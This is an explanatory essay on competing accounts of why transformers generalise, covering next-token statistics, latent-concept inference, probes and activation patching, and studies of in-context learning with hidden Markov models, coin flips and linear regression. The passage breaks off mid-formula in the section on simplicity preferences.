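# Next-token prediction or latent concept inference: what explains how transformers generalise

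## What the competing accounts claim and how they could be told apart

A transformer is a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It underlies the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train such a network on one task, predicting the next piece of a text from the text before it, and then turn it into an assistant.

Transformers process text as tokens, each about as long as a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten, so most prompts of any substantial length contain sequences that appear nowhere in the training data. A network that could only repeat stored continuations would fail on almost all of these prompts. Trained transformers mostly generalise, meaning that they predict well on text they didn't see in training, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that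 they learn statistics about which tokens follow which. Another is that they infer what lies behind a text, such as its topic or its author. A third is that the training procedure pushes the network's computation at each token to help predict tokens much further on.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

The forward pass is one run of the network, from input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token at every position. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer uses the vector at a position to compute a result, which it adds to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream.

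Much of the network processes each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and in language models of this kind it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, an introductory essay, gives the example "I saw a black swan and a grey goose. I fed the black…" To predict the word after the second "black", the network needs information about which animal was black, and attention can bring that from earlier in the text. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

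Training usually scores these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is −log p(the token that came next). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gave it 0.1. Averaged over many texts, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows each context. The loss does not depend on how the network computes those probabilities.

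The backward pass then computes, for each weight (an adjustable number in the network), how a small change to that weight would change the loss. The training program uses these quantities, called gradients, to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass and the weight updates happen only during training, not when a finished model answers a question.

### Three accounts

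The next-token account holds that a trained transformer has learned which tokens tend to follow which contexts, and that it generalises as far as new contexts resemble old ones. Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, a prominent defender of this view, wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper attacks the passage in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). The view's best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, and the essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* still recommends it as a description of how the models work.

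Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject this account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, but they describe its simplest form, in which the transformer is an enormous n-gram model. An n-gram model counts how often each run of n words occurs in the training text and turns the counts into probabilities for the next word. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" three times as often as "cat" does, the model gives "dog" three times the probability.

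That version is hard to hold literally, because most long contexts have a count of zero, which gives no prediction. A defender has to add that the network interpolates between contexts from its training, which is how *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* describes the view. The same essay mentions, as support for the view, that language models write better Python than OCaml, which has far less code online to learn from. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that inferred hidden variables would also do worse where it had few examples.

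Piper's essay is one of several from 2026 that object to calling language models next-token predictors. Her main objection is that the label leaves out later training. She asked GPT-2, a small, old model trained only to predict text, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with made-up history. Chatbots answer the question because developers also train them to follow instructions, and then to give responses that score well. Garrin McGoldrick similarly argues, in an essay that Stephen Downes summarises, that it would be strange to call a chess program a next-move predictor if it also learns from its own games which moves win. One of Piper's readers replied that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. Models trained only on prediction already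 cope with new text, and this needs explaining whether or not the reader is right about ChatGPT.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* raises a different objection, that the phrase confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing sums isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped a model's weights, but we can't infer from this what the weights compute. The essay gives the example of a study of how Claude predicts line breaks, in which Anthropic researchers found that the model tracks its place in the line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. This would have been hard to guess from the training task. Beckmann and Queloz also hold that we can learn little from the task about how a model carries it out.

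The distinction seems right, and it means that we can't conclude that a network contains only token statistics just because it was trained to predict tokens. But it doesn't show that the network represents anything like a topic or an author. The network can work out a position in a line by adding up characters already on the page.

The latent-concept account makes the stronger claim. A latent concept is a variable that shapes a text but is not written in it, such as its topic, task, author or rule. On this account the forward pass infers from the context which concepts are probable and predicts from them. Probability theory supplies the formula:

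p(next | context) = Σ over concepts of p(next | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

The left-hand side, computed this way, is the posterior predictive. The term p(concept | context) is how common the concept is to begin with, multiplied by how probable that concept makes the context, and rescaled so that the results for all concepts sum to one. For example, a text containing the words "add 5 ml of" could be a recipe or a laboratory report. The two would continue differently, so the formula mixes their predictions in proportion to how probable each kind of document is given the text so far.

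Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, defends this account in terms of belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the process that generates the data, given the tokens so far. He argues that networks learn to update these beliefs through next-token training. *I Predict Therefore I Am* presents a theorem that, under certain conditions, the network's internal vectors encode the logarithms of concept probabilities. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) identifies an algorithm that transformers use to infer which past tokens are relevant to a prediction.

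The formula is an identity, true of any distribution and any way of sorting texts by concept, so it does not support one account over another. The latent-concept account adds the empirical claim that the network computes something close to the right-hand side. If the claim is right, the residual stream should contain a quantity that tracks p(concept | context), and later layers should use it.

The context-prediction account starts from training. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so gradients from later losses reach the computation at earlier positions, and training rewards a position for working out things that help with many later tokens. Saying that "backward passes predict context tokens" makes sense only as shorthand for this claim about what training rewards, because a backward pass outputs gradients, not predictions. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) makes this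 argument, among others, and objects that "next-token prediction" suggests last-minute computation when the work on any one token has to serve all the tokens after it.

Each of those later losses is still a next-token loss, so the context-prediction account doesn't need a second training objective. It is also compatible with the latent-concept account, because a document's topic is relevant to thousands of later tokens, and a training signal from all of them should favour representing the topic early. It conflicts with the simple next-token account, because under context prediction we would expect some positions to hold information irrelevant to the very next token.

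### Two routes to the same number

A small example shows why good predictions don't settle any of this. Suppose there are two equally common types of document, and every token is "x" or "y". Each token is "x" with probability 0.9 in type A documents and 0.1 in type B documents, independently of the other tokens. The context so far is "x x".

The latent-concept route starts with the probability that each type produces "x x", which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for type A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for type B. Both types were equally likely at the start, so type A now has probability 0.81/0.82 = 0.988 and type B has 0.012. The next token is therefore "x" with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.890.

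Counting gives the same answer. In a large sample of these documents, the share that begins "x x x" is half of 0.729 + 0.001, and the share that begins "x x" is half of 0.81 + 0.01. The halves cancel, so dividing the first share by the second gives 0.730/0.820 = 0.890. Someone could compile a table of these three-token and two-token frequencies without knowing that there were two types of document.

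Both routes arrive at the true conditional probability, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, so a researcher cannot tell the accounts apart from correct outputs on the training distribution, however many they collect. Correct outputs don't determine the internal vectors either. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a network with perfect token probabilities can have internal vectors that vary in directions that don't affect those probabilities. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training objective to encourage coherent belief states, arguing that next-token training alone doesn't guarantee them.

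The table and the formula give different predictions when the context is longer than the table covers. For the context "y y y y x x", a table that looks back only two tokens again gives the next "x" a probability of 0.890. The formula uses all six tokens, gives type A a probability of 0.012, and gives the next "x" a probability of 0.110. A bigger table would match the formula here but go wrong on some longer context, because the number of entries doubles with every extra token.

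### Evidence that can separate the accounts

Four kinds of evidence can do better than a tally of correct predictions, and "generalisation" means something a little different in each.

Researchers can look at internal representations. In the example, they would check whether the residual stream holds a quantity that is 0.988 after "x x" and 0.012 after "y y y y x x". Generalisation here means that one internal variable takes the right value across contexts that express the same concept in different words. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where a direction in the model's internal vectors responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages, and in pictures.

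The best-known test is generalisation, meaning accuracy on contexts that had negligible probability in training, such as longer sequences, new combinations or new tasks. One example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on others, then much later improves sharply on examples outside the training set. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network is doing more than counting words, and note that it often becomes simpler at the same point. Failures are harder to interpret, because a network that fails on unfamiliar input may have no latent variables or may have inferred the wrong ones.

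A third option is to train the network on new data and measure generalisation as the change in its behaviour on inputs that the new data did not contain. Suppose researchers train the network from the example further on one-token documents, 82% of which are "x", the share expected if type A had risen from half of all documents to nine in ten. A network that stores the mix of types as a single quantity could adjust that quantity. Its prediction after "x y", where the two tokens cancel out as evidence, would then move from 0.5 to 0.82, although no new document contained "x y". A table would change only its entry for the first token. Training might well adjust a real network in some other way, so an experiment is needed to find out what happens.

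The remaining question is which losses produced a given feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream that tracks some variable. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) develops a way to estimate how much the immediate next-token loss contributed to a feature at a given position, and how much came from elsewhere in the sequence. Generalisation here means that losses in one part of a text produce a computation that the network also carries out in another. Two networks could learn the same feature for different reasons, so researchers have to trace or alter the training run as well as inspect the trained network.

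### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's internal vectors. They collect vectors for many inputs, label each with the variable's value (the document type, say), fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in such work between 2016 and 2019 that produced a rich catalogue of what these vectors contain. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists grammatical structure, factual associations and truthfulness among the things probes have recovered.

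A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it, as the two-document example illustrates. Each "x" multiplies the odds of type A by nine and each "y" divides them by nine, so the logarithm of the odds is (number of x's − number of y's) × log 9. Suppose a network copies the last two tokens into its residual stream and looks up its prediction in a table. This network has no representation of document types, but a linear probe could still exactly recover the log-odds of type A given those two tokens, because the probe itself would do the adding.

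*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which real networks also encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe has found is to remove that information and see whether the model performs worse, a method known as amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues tried this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task.

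Activation patching tests more directly whether the network uses the information it encodes. Researchers save an internal vector from a run on one input, substitute it for the corresponding vector during a run on a second input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, if a vector saved from "x x" carries the network's estimate of the document type, inserting it during a run on "y y" should raise the probability of another "x" from 0.110 to 0.890. But a vector carrying copies of the two tokens for a table lookup would have the same effect, so a good experiment replaces only the part of the vector thought to encode the type and leaves the record of the tokens unchanged.

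Probes and patching can disagree in both directions, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports for transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

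Patching has weaknesses. Results can depend on how researchers construct the second input and measure the effect. When they disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the damage looks smaller than it should. Hu and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that an effect on the output shows that a component matters but not what it does. They recommend that researchers first state the operation they think the component performs, then work out which downstream quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. If the component estimates document type, changing that estimate should shift the predictions for later tokens as well as the next one, by the amount the posterior predictive formula gives.

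## Inferring a document's hidden topic: the mixture of hidden Markov models

In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Given a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI did not explicitly train GPT-3 to learn from examples, and ordinary documents seldom jump from one person's nationality to an unrelated person's name. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers the latent-concept explanation. To predict the next word of a biography well, a network has to infer during training that the document is a biography. The same inference works on the prompt because all the examples come from one kind of document.

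### How the documents and prompts arise

The argument uses a simplified model of text called a hidden Markov model, which generates a sequence by moving through hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, then emits a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A reader sees only the tokens. In a biography the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the transition probabilities would make nationality likely to follow name.

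Xie and colleagues define a latent concept θ as such a table of transition probabilities. To generate each training document, they draw a concept from a prior distribution p(θ), then run the hidden Markov model with that concept for the whole document. The resulting distribution over documents is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

Prompts come from a different process, which keeps one concept, θ*, fixed. For each of n examples, the process draws a new starting state and runs the hidden Markov model for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. After them comes a test input without its output, which the network has to predict.

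The difficulty arises where one example in the prompt ends and the next begins. Biographies often go from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt goes from name to nationality to another name, a transition that hardly ever occurs in training. Standard theorems showing that Bayesian inference converges on the right answer typically require independent observations from the assumed distribution, and a prompt violates that requirement at every delimiter.

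### Why the wrong concepts drop out

Xie and colleagues assume that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. This turns the problem into one about probabilities, with no network in it. The posterior predictive formula adds up the concepts' predictions, weighting each by p(θ) × p(prompt | θ). Dividing every weight by p(prompt | θ*) does not change which output comes first, because it is the same number throughout. Each concept then has the weight

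p(θ) × exp(n·rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log[p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

The exponential is the likelihood ratio between a concept and the right one, written to show how it depends on the number of examples, n. For θ*, it always equals 1. For a wrong concept, rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. Eventually only θ* contributes to the sum, and the network predicts what someone who knew the concept would predict.

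We still need to show that rₙ settles below zero. This would be easy if the examples were fully independent, because the average log-likelihood ratio would approach minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two concepts. The KL divergence is the average of log(right probability / wrong probability) over tokens drawn from the right distribution, and it measures how much evidence each token gives against the wrong concept.

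In the training distribution, though, the whole prompt counts as a single document, and the hidden state at the end of one example affects the start of the next. Xie and colleagues limit the damage by assuming that no concept makes delimiters much more probable than another does. The dependence between examples then changes the likelihood by at most a constant factor per example, which gives

limit of rₙ(θ) < −(KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ) + ε_start + ε_delim

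Here KLⱼ is the divergence for the j-th token of an example, given the tokens before it. The term ε_start is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability that the right concept gives to any hidden state at the start of a document. The term ε_delim is larger when concepts differ more in how probable they make delimiters. The theorem's distinguishability condition requires the summed KL divergence to exceed the sum of the two error terms for every wrong concept, so that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins can remove.

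Suppose there are two possible tokens at each position, and the right concept gives one of them probability 0.8 while the wrong concept gives it 0.2. The divergence per token is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4 = 0.832. If there are also ten hidden states, all equally probable at the start, and delimiters are equally common under both concepts, then ε_start is log 10 = 2.303 and ε_delim is zero. Two-token examples provide 1.664 units of evidence, too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply. Three-token examples provide 2.495, just above the threshold of 2.303. The wrong concept's weight then falls by a factor of about 1.2 per example, so it takes 24 examples to reach 1%. With five-token examples the factor is 6.4, and three examples are enough to reach 1%.

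These figures are pessimistic because the bound applies the penalty for the least probable starting state to every example. When the condition fails, Xie and colleagues prove the weaker result that a concept the prompt can't distinguish from θ* must make similar predictions. Under further assumptions, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The sum runs over all k tokens of an example, so both the inputs and the outputs count as evidence about the task. The theorem also requires θ* to be one of the concepts in the training distribution. It does not explain how a network could learn a new task from a prompt. Work on linear regression addresses that question directly.

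### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues then trained networks on an artificial dataset of this kind, called GINC. Each hidden state in GINC pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, such as "Einstein" with "nationality". A lookup table shared by all concepts maps each pair to a token. Entities change slowly, with at least a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. Each concept is a transition table that governs how properties change. GINC has five equally probable concepts and 1,000 training documents, with about 10 million tokens in total. The vocabulary has 50, 100 or 150 tokens.

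The experiments used GPT-2-style transformers with 4, 12 or 16 layers. They also used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and has a fixed-size memory. The prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, with 2,500 prompts for each combination of number and length. An answer was correct if it matched the most probable token under the prompt's concept.

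Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, as the theory implies. The results below are for 64 examples of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs, with the loss on held-out documents in brackets.

| Network | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% (1.50) | 67.4% (1.59) | 92.8% (1.45) |
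| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% (1.33) | 84.6% (1.42) | 98.4% (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% (1.33) | 88.7% (1.43) | 98.1% (1.28) |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% (1.35) | 95.8% (1.44) | 99.2% (1.31) |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so each token reveals more about the state that produced it.

Three further tests used the 4-layer transformer. In the first, the training data came from a single concept, and extra examples in the prompt made no difference to accuracy. That isn't very surprising, since a network trained on only one concept has no others to distinguish it from. In the second, the training data contained every possible transition between tokens but at random, and in-context learning failed again. This is more informative, because it rules out the idea that training on each pair of neighbouring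 tokens is enough. The third test kept the normal training data but drew the prompts from five new random concepts, and the network failed on these too.

The failure on new concepts is consistent with a network that selects among concepts learned in training. A defender of the next-token account would also expect this failure, since the statistics of the new concepts appear nowhere in the training data. GINC shows that the structure of the training data matters for in-context learning, but it is much less useful for determining what the network does with that structure.

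### From the ideal predictor to actual networks

The theorem describes any system that fits the training distribution exactly, even an impossibly large table of frequencies, so it can't explain how a transformer arrives at its predictions. Good performance on GINC doesn't explain this either, because an LSTM, which has no attention, did better than transformers with three or four times as many parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because an LSTM's step-by-step memory resembles a hidden Markov model.

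The table also shows that models with similar held-out loss can differ in accuracy on prompts, which the theorem does not explain. With a vocabulary of 50, the LSTM had a slightly worse loss than the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers, but its accuracy was 11 to 15 points higher. The two transformers had the same loss, 1.33, and the larger one was more accurate, but that gap is weaker evidence because the 95% intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap and the gap disappears with a vocabulary of 150.

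A likely reason is that the loss averages over ordinary documents, and prompts almost never occur among them. Two networks can fit the documents equally well and treat the joins between a prompt's examples differently. If so, assuming an exact fit leaves out the interesting question of how a network that only approximately fits its training data behaves on text far from that data.

Other results on GINC resemble the behaviour of large models. Xie and colleagues tested ten sets of four examples in all 24 orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. On a different version of the data, prompts with no examples sometimes gave higher accuracy than prompts with a few, possibly because the odd format interferes with prediction until there are enough examples to compensate. They also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which involves completing the last word of a passage. Accuracy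 was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones, even though the test passages were short. The theory implies that longer examples should help, but a difference of less than one point is weak support.

### Prompts with wrong labels

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model or knows their prior probabilities, so researchers have to test the account through its consequences. One consequence is that inputs help to identify a task even when the outputs are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones barely lowered accuracy in a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more.

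This could follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model weighs two concepts, one with normal labels and one with reversed labels, each allowing for 5% errors. A correctly labelled example favours the normal concept by 19 to 1, and a wrongly labelled one favours the reversed concept by the same ratio. About half of all random labels are correct, so the evidence roughly cancels and the result depends on the prior, which presumably favours normal labels heavily. If every label is reversed, every example favours the reversed concept. Five examples would then outweigh even prior odds of a million to one, because 19⁵ is about 2.5 million.

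In tests with reversed labels, only some models made this switch. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt and 22.5% with all of them reversed, where a complete switch would have given 0%. The GPT-3 models' scores fell only to the level of guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested small models, swapping positive and negative in sentiment tasks and rotating three labels in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

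The latent-concept account can explain all this if we assume that small models lack the reversed concept or give it a very low prior. But unless someone measures the prior independently, a similar assumption could explain almost any result.

The experiment with random labels also fits less well than it first appears. A third possible concept is that the labels are unrelated to the text and each has probability 0.5. On the figures above, each random label favours this concept over the normal one by an average factor of 2.3, or about 590,000 after sixteen examples. An ideal reasoner with this concept available would soon start guessing. The models' accuracy barely fell, so either this concept had an extremely low prior or the models weren't updating on the labels in this way.

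### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that does not require knowing the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner starts with every bias of the coin equally probable and then sees three heads in four flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Now suppose the reasoner samples the next flip from this prediction and treats it as real. The probability of heads becomes 5/7 after a sampled head and 4/7 after a sampled tail. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before.

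Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A coherent reasoner's predictions must have the property because data it invents contain no new information, and so can't change its predictions on average. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients in which only 50 results are in and a language model fills in the rest. If the model's predictions aren't a martingale, its conclusion about the drug can depend on which missing patient it fills in first.

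Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on simulated coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and short descriptions of patients. In the coin experiment, the models were given 50 flips and then generated either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, models departed from that range more often. In one bell-curve setting, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other bell-curve settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient descriptions. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

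This follows if the model should treat the data as exchangeable, as it should in a drug trial. A failure counts less clearly against the kind of inference that Xie and colleagues describe. Hidden Markov models generate ordered text, so even an exact posterior predictive for their mixture can change systematically from one step to the next. A model trained on web pages may likewise be right to assign some probability to a list of coin flips ending or turning into something else. Falck and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If there is a 1% chance at each step that the model stops treating the list as coin flips, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. That could account for some of the failures on long sequences, but hardly for the clear failures on the bell curve.

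Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in one sequence, so that it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, and extra training reduced the drift. They suggest that the model has a coherent belief but doesn't reach it immediately. But on one set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 50% when they estimated the model's belief from these long sequences and 78% when they asked the question directly. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently restored accuracy to 78%. It seems at least as likely that the model was coming to agree with its own earlier output, and Kim and colleagues themselves say that stable predictions are necessary for Bayesian inference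 but not enough to establish it.

Recent models can follow Bayes' rule very well if they are allowed to work through the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on fictional proteins, so that the answers could not have appeared in training, and compared the models' stated probabilities with the correct ones as experimental results came in. Models answering without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models computed the posterior exactly where a formula existed, and came close where none did if they could run code. But writing out a calculation or a program takes many forward passes, so these results tell us little about whether a single forward pass infers a latent concept.

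### Coin flips and counting

Other studies measure how far a model's predictions are from Bayesian ones, instead of testing for an exact match. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads, and that models without instruction training largely ignored a statement in the prompt about how biased the coin was. Actual flips changed the predictions much more. Size made no clear difference in the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

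To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not match the models' predictions. The match was much better, and in some cases nearly perfect, when they multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ at each step. The best γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, so a flip ten places back counted 28% as much as the latest one. They describe this as Bayesian updating with a short memory. However, estimating the frequency of heads from recent flips would produce much the same curve, and they chose γ to fit each model, so the good match is only modest evidence for either description.

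Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply to the martingale test in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that a model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data cannot be exactly Bayesian, and measure the effect in the units of the training loss. After 256 simulated coin flips, the loss of Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba) was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than that of the Bayesian reference, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. The expected loss from predicting a fair coin flip is one bit. They obtained these figures after mixing a small uniform component into the model's probabilities so that none could reach zero.

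They also traced the dependence on order to the transformer's information about token positions. When they reset the position numbers so that every example appeared to be in the same place, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, with a small rise in the loss. On a task in which the first example had special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model needs information about order to process ordinary text, so it is not surprising if some sensitivity remains when order doesn't matter.

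Small predictive errors don't show how the model makes its predictions. Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen with a forecaster that uses the frequencies so far. With four possible symbols and only four observations, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian reference by 0.76 bits, mainly because the simple forecaster gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen. Against a forecaster that first adds one to every count, the advantage was only 0.012 bits. Adding one to each count gives exactly the same predictions as Bayes' rule when all biases are equally probable at the start, but it is also an easy procedure to follow without inferring a hidden bias.

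Activation patching left the same ambiguity. Chlon and colleagues took the part of Qwen's internal vectors that carried the counts in one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. This restored most of the difference between the two predictions, with a score of 0.88 in one layer, while random parts of the same size restored none of it. So the model keeps a running count in its residual stream and uses it to predict. But for a coin, the counts contain all the information the flips give about its bias, so a network that infers the bias needs the same numbers as one that only tallies tokens.

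## Known tasks or new ones: in-context linear regression

The hidden Markov model theorem leaves open whether a transformer can learn a new task from examples. Linear regression is a good way to test this because researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would answer if it assumed that only the training tasks were possible, and what it would answer if it assumed that any task was.

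Each sequence has a hidden rule w, a list of numbers. Each example in the sequence pairs an input x, a list of the same length, with an output y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Because the outputs are numbers, training minimises the squared error instead of the cross-entropy loss. The rule is a latent concept because it shapes every output but never appears in the sequence.

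### Two ideal predictors

Suppose all the training sequences come from a fixed list of M rules, each equally common. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss estimates w by averaging over the list, with more weight on rules that fit the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(sum of rule i's squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. The prediction is ŵ·x, which is the mean of the posterior predictive with the M rules as the concepts.

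Ridge regression ignores the list:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs so far (one row per example), y is the column of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. When each input is a single number, the formula reduces to ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Ridge regression is also Bayesian: it is the right method if you start out believing that each entry of w comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a belief that excludes no rule.

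Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training list contains just two rules, y = x and y = −x. The prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which suggest y = 2x, and asks about x = 3. The rule y = x misses the two outputs by 1 and 2, while y = −x misses them by 3 and 6, so list averaging gives practically all the weight to y = x and predicts 3. Ridge regression gives ŵ = 10/5.25 = 1.905 and predicts 5.71, close to the correct 6. If the pairs had been (1, 1) and (2, 2), which fit a rule on the list, list averaging would have predicted 3.00 and ridge regression 2.86. Using the list therefore improves accuracy slightly on familiar rules but reduces it much more on new ones.

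### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of rules in the list, M, to see which predictor a transformer comes to resemble. They drew the M rules once from the bell curve but generated new inputs and noise for every sequence, so they could add rules without changing the amount of data. Each rule and each input had eight entries, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, trained on 128 million sequences.

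With up to about 64 rules, the transformer matched list averaging, so it did well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it began to beat list averaging on new rules. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) rules, it did about as well on new ones as ridge regression, while list averaging with the same rules was still much worse.

More training should push a model towards list averaging, because that gives the lowest training loss. Raventós and colleagues saw this with 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ rules when they doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences per rule. With 2¹⁵ or more rules, the extra training instead made the model's predictions more like those of ridge regression. They call this turning point the task-diversity threshold.

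The transformer did better on new rules than a smoothed version of the list-averaging predictor, which replaced each rule with a cloud of nearby rules and used the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The threshold also rose only modestly with input size, to about 2¹⁵ rules for inputs with 16 entries and 2¹⁶ for inputs with 32, although the number of rules needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially. Both results are evidence against the idea that the network interpolates between rules it has stored.

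Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour non-Bayesian because list averaging is the Bayesian answer for the training distribution, and above the threshold the transformer departs from it, which makes its training loss somewhat higher. This is a difficulty for the explanation given by Xie and colleagues, who assume that the network fits its training distribution exactly. Here an exact fit would make it fail on new rules.

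### A preference for simple predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that whether the behaviour is Bayesian depends on the prior. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian if the prior covers all the rules that could have been on the list. This is mathematically correct, but it is a weak reply on its own, because a great many predictors are Bayesian under some prior. The training data contain only M rules, so something else has to explain why the network behaves as if there were more.

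Their explanation is that training trades off fit against complexity. A program for list averaging has to store every rule, so it gets longer as the list grows, while a program for ridge regression stays the same length. They treat the trained network as a weighted mixture of the two predictors and give a formula for the odds of list averaging, which they call the memorising predictor:

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

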